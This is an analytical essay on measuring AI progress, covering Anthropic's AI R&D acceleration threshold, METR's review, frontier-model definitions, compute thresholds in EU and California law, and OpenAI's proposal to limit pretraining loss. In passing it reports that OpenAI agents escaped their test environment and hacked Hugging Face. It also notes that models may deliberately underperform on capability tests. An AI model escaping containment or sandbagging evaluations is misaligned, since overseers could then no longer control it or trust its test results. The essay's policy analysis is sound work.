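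Anthropic attributed the jump to its human researchers, so by its account the second condition was not met. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was also somewhat reassuring because it scored one point above the earlier trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview.

The condition about causes is hard to check, partly because people disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work to double progress. Anthropic had put the figure at around 40 times, but Cotra estimates about ten. Progress comes from computing power and better methods. If methods supply between half and two-thirds of it, they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total while computing power grows at its old rate. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of research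 labour, so doubling or tripling that rate takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra's estimate is above this range because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that researchers working four times as fast would make progress 1.75 times as fast. Cotra's reasoning gives a similar figure, about 1.7, if methods supply two-thirds of progress. Both calculations suggest that Anthropic's figure of 40 was too reassuring, though they depend on a simple formula and on what staff believe about their own productivity.

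Staff surveys are a weak basis for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on one, and METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

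A general index can rise very little when the ability that matters most for this threshold rises a great deal. One example is Model 2, an internal system that the August 2026 Risk Report revealed. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Claude Mythos 5, about a month of progress at the older rate. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't bother to give Model 2 a wide range of skills because it was only for internal use.

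The public version of that report said AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

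### METR's estimate and the redactions

METR then made its own estimate, as described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

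With a threshold of 2, the difference between 1.9 and 2.1 matters a lot for the policy but is far too small for these data to detect. Reading the confidence interval as a probability gives a roughly 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. The estimate also depends on including unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the figure at about 1.7 without the newest of them.

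When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The mix of tests may also matter. If the AECI has a larger share of coding tasks than the public index, it gives extra weight to what Claude models do best. That would be a flaw in a general index but may be useful here, since much AI research is coding.

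"Twice as fast" also depends on treating equal steps on the AECI as equal amounts of progress. On the invented scale U, which doubles with every ten ECI points, a steady rise of 15 points a year would make each year's gain 2.8 times the last. Under a rule based on U, the pace of progress would count as having at least doubled every year, even if nobody was working any faster. A sudden break is safer to measure, because the slopes immediately before and after it have the same ratio on any smooth scale. But METR's comparison covers a year and a half on one side and a year on the other, which is long enough for the choice of scale to affect the result.

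Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors besides AI probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in methods, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

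Anthropic's reason is fair, because advice on how to improve models faster would make the danger worse. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the part of the threshold that the index can't measure. METR took no payment for the work apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that there were redactions, which counts in its favour. It also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that until now nearly all such information had come from the companies themselves.

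### One speed-up or two?

The best objection to METR's conclusion comes from the blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment on the report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the public ECI, the best models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. This reflected faster improvement at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If the whole field had sped up both times, it would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company's rate has doubled only once.

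Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough in 2024 to do the research. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up can't have the same cause as OpenAI's, since it came a year later, when Anthropic began using reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale. If so, the first condition of Anthropic's threshold might be met, but the second would not.

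There is good evidence that reasoning training can double the slope of a trend. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that a separate trend for reasoning models fit best, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. So a doubled slope on its own is weak evidence about whether AI is doing the research.

Cotra replies that the pace may have picked up for a mixture of reasons, while AI is now most of what sustains it. That is possible, particularly if the early gains from reasoning training are running out. But METR's grounds for it are redacted, so outsiders have to weigh nostalgebraist's public evidence against private evidence they haven't seen. METR's staff knew far more about Anthropic's training than any commentator did, so their view deserves some weight, but not enough to dismiss the objection.

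dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests a mixed explanation. A single jump when Anthropic moved to the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits METR's graph well. A larger model could account for the jump, and AI's help for some of the rest. METR's data do count against a jump with no change of slope afterwards. But with a slope of 1.63, Anthropic would be well short of a doubling.

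Evidence from OpenAI might help, since its models are nearly as good as Anthropic's and should speed up its own research too. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that researchers' use of coding tools had risen about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as a reason to doubt METR's conclusion, but it is a modest one, because a shortage of computing power could hold down the number of experiments while AI made each one more useful, and Anthropic may be using its models differently.

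If Anthropic has simply caught up on reasoning training, its scores should keep rising steadily at the new rate, or slow down as the method matures. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, they should rise faster and faster. The latest figures don't yet show which explanation is right. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, reports that an internal Anthropic model has reached an AECI of 186.3, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public one. At 29 points a year, that is a lead of about three months, which someone replying to Lifland describes as on trend.

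Anthropic's threshold also covers a doubling that the company expects but hasn't yet observed. In early November, Cotra reports, the company said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Counting expected progress is probably the most useful part of the rule, because a company that waited for a clear doubling on the AECI would go through months of faster progress before the data confirmed it.

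### Can a general score rule out a specific danger?

An average can show whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold only when the average is very low or very high. Suppose an index averages four scores between 0 and 100, and the threshold is 70 in biology. The biology score can't be higher than four times the average, so an average below 17.5 proves that biology is below 70. An average above 92.5 proves that biology is above 70, because the other three scores can't exceed 100. Between those figures, biology could be on either side of the threshold. With ten capabilities, the lower figure falls to 7. Even a geometric mean of 0 doesn't rule out a high biology score, because a model with 100 in biology and 0 in anything else gets 0 overall.

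Scores on different abilities tend to rise together, so a general score is better evidence than these limits suggest. Suppose general ability and ability in biology are both normally distributed across models, and the danger threshold is one standard deviation above the average for biology. The chance that a model with a given level of general ability is over the threshold depends on the correlation between the two abilities.

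| Correlation | Model of average general ability | Model one standard deviation below average |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 1% | under 0.001% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4% |

Epoch AI found a typical correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, which is close to the middle row. So a low general score is decent evidence that an ordinary model is harmless, especially one far behind the leaders. Spending less on testing such a model would be reasonable, but a 0.9% chance of missing a biological danger is too high to justify skipping the tests.

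These correlations also come mostly from models that developers built to be good at many things. A developer who trains a model on biology alone can give it a low general score and a high biology score, whatever the correlation among other models. D's developer might have made it that way on purpose, even though D would be surprising under the table's assumptions.

Comparing models within a risk area works much better. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer clears a new model if it scores consistently lower on biology tests than an older model already judged safe. The older model must have been safe without special safeguards, or the new one must have the same safeguards. This is a dominance ordering that uses only the capabilities relevant to the risk. If B was safe with a biology score of 55, C is probably safe with 45. D isn't cleared, however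 low its mathematics score is.

Low scores on the right tests can still mislead if a model refuses to answer or deliberately underperforms. What a model can do also depends on the tools it has. The Frontier Model Forum advises that a new modality, such as one that could help with laboratory work, may deserve thorough testing even in a model below the frontier on general benchmarks.

A general index is more useful for deciding when to run the specific tests than for replacing them. A large rise is a good reason to repeat all of them, because abilities usually improve together, but it is risky to skip them just because the index hasn't risen. If Anthropic had tested again only after a gain of five AECI points, it would have missed Model 2's jump on the research test. Running a cheap test in each risk area for every new model, however small its general gain, would catch many such cases.

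## Which models count as frontier models when none leads everywhere?

Someone has to decide which models are worth checking against a danger threshold. Most policies and laws call these "frontier" models, and several define the term by comparison with the best existing models. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed commitments that define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, uses almost the same words for the general-purpose models it regulates most strictly.

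That definition works well if one model is the best at everything. When different models lead in different areas, it can be read in several ways, which give different frontier models for the invented table.

| Reading of "match or exceed the most advanced models" | Models that count |
|---|---|
| Matches the best score on every capability | None |
| Matches the best score on at least one capability | A, B and D |
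| No other model dominates it | A, B and D |
| Comes within five points of the top of the equal-weight index | A and B |
| Tops the equal-weight index | A |

The first reading is the most literal, but the drafters can't have meant it, because it would usually leave the category empty. For example, no model led all nine tests when Artificial Analysis launched its current index.

The second and third readings agree here, but they don't always. Suppose a new model, L, scores 70 in coding, 75 in mathematics, 65 in biology and 60 in cybersecurity. It is second-best in all four, so it doesn't count as a frontier model under the second reading. But no other model dominates it, and its average of 67.5 is the highest of the five. Most people would find it odd for a definition to include D and leave out L, though such a definition might be right for a rule about biological weapons.

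The phrase "the most advanced models" is also circular, because picking those models requires an ordering. Suppose a regulator uses the index to name A and B as the most advanced. D fails if a model has to match one of them on every capability, but passes if matching one of them on a single capability is enough. C would also pass the looser test if its biology score rose from 45 to 50, which is A's score.

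Whether a model counts as a frontier model also depends on the date of the models it is compared with. Comparing each model with today's best excludes last year's leader, even though it is no less dangerous than it was. Fixing the comparison at one date avoids this, but newer models keep qualifying until the category includes ordinary ones. The choice depends on whether the rule is meant to find models that could do serious harm or models that might do something nobody has seen before.

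### What company policies compare

The Frontier Model Forum's founding announcement in 2023 used a stricter definition than the Seoul commitments, describing frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Under that wording, a model that only ties with the leader doesn't count. Both definitions also require a wide variety of tasks, so a system that only did biology would not qualify, however good it was. D meets this requirement because it can do some of everything.

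Companies' own safety policies mostly use more practical tests to decide which models to assess. The last column below assumes that the relevant company had built D.

| Policy | How it selects models | Type of test | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Compares a new model with the last one fully assessed, using effective compute in risk-relevant fields | Comparison with earlier models | Selected if its biology gain is large enough |
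| OpenAI, April 2025 | Covers each new frontier model, with o1 and o3 as examples, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains | Judgement | Selected if staff notice the gain in biology |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Covers new frontier models, then later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance | Judgement and comparison with earlier models | Probably selected if it follows a weaker model in biology |
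| Meta, February 2025 | Asks whether a model could enable one of a list of catastrophes | List of outcomes | Selected if biological attacks are considered early enough |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Runs benchmarks for a list of general abilities, then looks more closely at models with frontier-level results | List of capabilities | Could be missed |

Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports have since made the timing of an assessment depend less on a comparison between two models.

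None of these policies uses a published index with a cut-off. That is sensible, because changing the weights or tests can easily reorder the leaders, but it lets the company that would have to do the extra work decide what counts as "frontier".

Microsoft's list is the most explicit. Its "leading indicator assessment" covers general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, long documents, spatial understanding, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering. These are meant to be early signs of more dangerous abilities, and for most models they probably are, because scores on different tests tend to rise together. D is the exception, because it is weak at coding but scores 75 in biology. If Microsoft averaged science with mathematics, D would get 62.5 to B's 70, and its biology score would show up only if somebody looked at the science tests separately.

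Comparing a model with its developer's earlier models field by field can reveal gains that don't show up in a general index. Suppose D's developer had previously built C. D's average is slightly lower than C's, so a general index would show no progress, but a field-by-field comparison would show a 30-point gain in biology. However, this method could miss a company that catches up with its competitors in steps that are each too small to require a new assessment.

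### High-impact capabilities in the EU

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which mainly means models with "high-impact capabilities". It defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The word "recorded" suggests that published results matter, which would leave out a company's stronger unreleased models. The Act says evaluators should use appropriate tools, including benchmarks, but it doesn't say how to combine the results.

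In practice, the Act avoids most of the difficulty by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs, or basic arithmetic steps). The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results, model size and number of users.

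D could therefore escape the presumption and still be designated, depending on how the Commission read the definition and whether anyone had told it about D's biology score. The power to designate is useful, but it's slower than a rule that applies automatically.

### The EU's reference-model rule

Companies that sign the Code of Practice accompanying the AI Act agree to have outside experts evaluate their riskiest models, but they can skip this for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, called the reference model. The new model's scores must be no higher than the reference model's on every relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also have no reason to expect materially different risks, and must know of no difference in design, tools or safeguards that would make the new model more dangerous.

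The condition on scores is a dominance test, like the relative capability assessments that some developers already use. If A is the reference model, C passes, but D fails because it scores 75 on biology and A scores 50. A rule that compared averages would have passed D easily, because D averages 50 and A averages 65.

The rule is less strict than it sounds because the code applies it to one risk at a time. D fails against A for biological risk, but it could pass for cyberattacks if the relevant tests were coding and cybersecurity, where it is 40 and 35 points behind A. Its developer would then need outside evaluators for biological risk but not for cyberattacks. B is a closer case because it is well behind A on coding and cybersecurity but five points ahead in biology, and someone would have to decide whether five points is negligible.

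Dominance suits this purpose better than a leaderboard. A leaderboard isn't much use if it leaves most pairs of models unranked, but a safety rule can require a full evaluation of every unranked model.

A practical argument also supports the rule. Somebody who already has A gains nothing measurable from C. Adding D raises their best biology score from 50 to 75, and they can still use A for its much better coding. The Frontier Model Forum warns that testing one model at a time can miss this gain, because attackers could combine two models with complementary strengths to get past obstacles that neither could alone.

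Noise is the main difficulty, as with any dominance test. If each model answers 100 separate questions on each test, C will score at or below A on all four only about half the time. Allowing C to score up to five points higher on each test raises that to about 80%. But if each cleared model became the reference for the next, five steps could add 25 points. Developers should therefore keep comparing new models with the one that had the full evaluation.

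Developers also have some control over the list of tests. Here they are tempted to leave benchmarks out, since every extra test is another chance to fail, whereas with a Pareto front they are tempted to add them. The word "relevant" therefore matters, and it would be safer for regulators, rather than developers, to choose the tests. The tests also have to be run the same way. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may implement and score the same benchmark differently, and those differences could easily produce a two-point lead.

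### Compute and revenue in American law

American lawmakers have mostly avoided measuring capability. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that their bills often use a high threshold for training compute. The main example is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, whose threshold is ten times the EU's. According to National Law Review, the law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

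The law then places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers," those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that an earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and that legislators raised it to answer the bill's opponents. They also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same $500 million revenue test, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the news site The Paypers.

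Little can be inferred about a model from its developer's revenue. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford safety staff and audits, and a revenue threshold spares university laboratories a lot of paperwork. But if a small company built D, its revenue would not bring it under the main duties, and the compute used for D probably would not either. In SB 53, the California Legislature (2025) acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this might require another law.

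Models can be ranked by training compute, which orders every pair as an index does, but this order can disagree with dominance. Suppose the four invented models had these training runs.

| Model | Training compute | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵ |
|---|---:|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| B | 8 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| C | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| D | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

California's line would cover C and not B, even though B is better than C at everything. B's developer simply trained it more efficiently.

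### Claude models below the line

Cases like B are common. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high.

The figure covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). California's SB 53 counts all of these stages towards its threshold, so most of this year's Claude models are probably not frontier models under that law. If the figure had covered only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage, the later stages might still have put the models over the threshold.

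That doesn't take Anthropic outside the law, because a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the line. Vladimir_Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, points out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Anthropic also publishes long safety reports on its models whether or not a law requires them, so the gap matters more for a developer that would publish only what it had to.

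A model trained with slightly under 10²⁶ operations exceeds the EU's threshold almost tenfold, so it could be presumed to carry systemic risk in Europe but not count as a frontier model in California. Kaplan's statement isn't enough to tell how many Claude models fall between the two thresholds, since some used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations.

Anthropic now wants a lower training-compute threshold in American law too. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, McCandlish said that the company had always called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point and that since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do. Anthropic's request for a rule that would cover more of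 its own models is at least some evidence that it believes 10²⁶ is too high.

A tenfold cut in the threshold wouldn't last long, though. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it falls tenfold in about 15 months. A threshold meant to catch all models above a fixed level of ability would have to keep falling at this rate, while one meant to catch only the leaders might have to rise as companies build larger data centres. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, and legislators rarely say which they intend.

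McCandlish also blamed the compute line for a gap in the law that came to light this year, when OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But lowering the line to 10²⁵ might not have made the hack reportable, because SB 53 also limits the kinds of incident that companies must report, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

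### What a compute count leaves out

Epoch AI set out the wider case against using training compute to identify frontier models in an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining fairly reliably produced a better model. Since then, developers have found several other ways to improve models.

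Reasoning training gets more capability out of each operation. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a graduate-level science test and 95% on hard mathematics problems, while GPT-4o scored 48% and 50%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though it is a guess that o1 was built on GPT-4o. No plausible compute threshold would separate two models whose totals differ by 10%, yet o1 was clearly much more capable. DeepSeek's R1-Zero similarly went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition, using about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining had taken.

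California's law counts the extra compute used for reasoning training, but adding up operations treats them all as equally useful. In that respect, a compute total is a weighted index with equal weights, and nobody has good evidence for better weights.

Distillation is harder to count. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" to imitate its outputs. Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, producing the outputs took 2 × 10²⁵, and training the student took 6 × 10²⁵. The student's total depends on which of these belong to it:

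| What counts | Student's total | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---:|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| That plus the teacher's outputs | 8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| That plus a tenth of the teacher's training, if it has ten students | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| That plus all of the teacher's training | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for a model's original training run and for its developer's later modifications, but does not cover the compute used to train a separate teacher model from which it was distilled. Epoch AI says that policies typically count only the student's training run. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which included models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

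The laws also differ on synthetic data (training text written by another model). The EU counts the compute used to generate it, while President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, did not. That compute can be substantial. Epoch AI puts it at about a quarter of the pretraining compute for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case. Reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, also use a lot of compute, and Epoch AI says current rules leave them out entirely.

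Finally, a model can improve after training ends. Epoch AI's examples include OpenAI's o3, which does much better with tools, and Claude Code, which makes a Claude model better at programming by connecting it to other software. A compute count doesn't reflect either improvement. But a capability test run without the right tools would also miss them, so this is a weaker objection to compute in particular than the other two.

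### The case for compute

Compute still has advantages that no capability measure can match. As Epoch AI points out, developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and the totals are comparable across companies. A benchmark score isn't available until there is a model to test, and a test at the end of training comes too late to have safeguards ready by then or to monitor a dangerous training run in progress.

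Refusals, deliberate underperformance and favourable benchmarks can distort a model's scores, but they don't change how many operations were used to train it. A start-up that rents a few hundred chips can also tell, without legal advice, that it is far below a compute threshold.

The claim that training compute is "easy to verify" needs qualification. Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing Anthropic's figures had a downside. Outsiders had estimated those figures for years, usually too high. An auditor with access to a company's records can check the total, but the public can't. Even an auditor first needs a rule for how to count teacher models and synthetic data, because the total depends on it.

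The best defence of compute is that it only has to show which models deserve a closer look. Epoch AI still expects frontier capabilities to appear at the top of the range of spending. False alarms do little harm for that purpose, because the closer look will clear C. Missed models are a bigger problem, and Kaplan's disclosure shows that a line at 10²⁶ already misses many, though not that compute has stopped mattering. One commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that better methods have since cut what such a model needs to a third, which would still be 10²⁶. If that is roughly right, a line at 10²⁵ would catch any new model of that class for a while.

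### Covering developers instead of models

Some of these problems go away if the law covers companies rather than models. Once a company has trained one model above the line, the law could require it to test everything it releases. If the same developer made A and D, it would have to test both, and nobody would have to decide whether D was a frontier model. Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations as one way to avoid arguments over which compute counts. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists design choices that California still has to make, including which companies such policies should cover.

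California may go further. The state recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Read literally, that would include D's developer even if D were its only model. But independent testing is expensive, and a state that required the same tests of every small company would either drive many of them away or end up with very light tests. It would soon need a way to decide which models to test thoroughly.

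A combined rule would probably do better than either compute or a general index. It could cover any model above 10²⁵ operations, plus any model that beats the best existing score on a short list of tests in dangerous fields. With the compute figures above, the first part would cover A, B and C, and the second would cover D. The second part uses the "best on at least one capability" reading, but only for capabilities that could cause serious harm, so the top score on a translation test would not by itself qualify a model. D's developer would have to run a biology test before release, which is a much smaller burden than a full safety assessment.

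## Can one number serve as a shared limit on AI development?

Rules about frontier models determine which companies have to test and report. A shared limit would go further, because a company that reached it would have to stop making stronger models until it met some condition. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow AI development together, but nobody had agreed how to measure its pace. Two months later OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that developers should compare models by pretraining loss. This is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, measured before the later stages of training.

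Under this proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a named milestone, and then the next limit would apply. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers (reported by the German news site KIberblick, 2026, in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*).

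### Pretraining loss

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its loss is

−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, if the loss is calculated with natural logarithms. OpenAI measures loss on code that it wrote for its own codebase and excludes from training. GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 on this code and a recent model about 0.76, which correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. The recent model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

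Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks because models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark, whereas loss has served as the same measure for years. Loss also summarizes a wide range of abilities, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. A company could then decide whether to continue before that stage turned a strong base model into a capable agent.

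The main evidence is that new abilities have appeared as loss fell. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. Models below 0.8 were much better at cybersecurity and mathematics. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects more abilities that transform the field between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. He thinks AI research could see a similar burst of results as early as 2027.

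That is a decent reason to watch loss closely, but a weaker reason to set a limit at any particular value. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would depend on a guess about what a model with a loss just below that can do.

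Pachocki concedes several weaknesses. Each company measures loss on its own data, so the values aren't directly comparable. Loss doesn't show which tasks a model can do or reflect the large gains from reasoning at length before answering. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some text is unpredictable however good the model is. On OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.73 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.70, but only a twelfth if it were 0.40.

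The unknown floor makes it hard to space the limits sensibly, because a step of 0.03 might be a small improvement or an enormous one. Deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed limit doesn't require knowing the floor, only whether the model's value or the limit is lower.

### When loss and capability disagree

In December, Kaplan replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it, and capping it may push them towards riskier training. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, lists the figures, including scores on the AECI, the index that Anthropic also uses in its safety policy.

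| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| | Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |

Loss and the AECI both measure progress, but they can rank two models in opposite orders, just as coding and mathematics scores can. GPT-4.5 has a lower, and so better, loss than o3, but it scores 12 points lower on the AECI. A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's August model also swap order between the two measures, but their AECI scores are only 1.6 points apart, which could be noise.

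The three Sonnets have the same loss to three decimal places, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest AECI, so it dominates the other two. A limit on loss would have treated all three alike, even though their AECI rose by more than ten points.

These cases are strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which already includes other measurements. Stopping GPT-4.5 might not have been a mistake either, since later training can achieve more with a better base model. Unlike a limit on the AECI, which restricts what a model can do now, a loss limit restricts how capable later training could make it.

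### A break in one trend

The two measures also give different dates for when progress sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that METR's full range for the speed-up is four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

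OpenAI has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the old rate, reaching those levels would take about one and a half to two and a half years. If Pachocki is right about what lies in that range, companies have little time to agree on a limit above it.

But the recent rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce a steep fall in loss without any help from AIs doing research. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation. It is plausible, especially because GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being released almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz notes.

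Measurement error could also explain part of the flat stretch. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz worries that the published figures may not correct for this. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

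Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster this year, though less sharply. It fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. An unreleased model reached 0.225 in November, so the loss has fallen roughly twice as fast since April.

Neither the ECI nor METR's index, the MCI, shows a break in trend in early 2026. The ECI began rising faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. OpenAI's loss was barely changing at that time.

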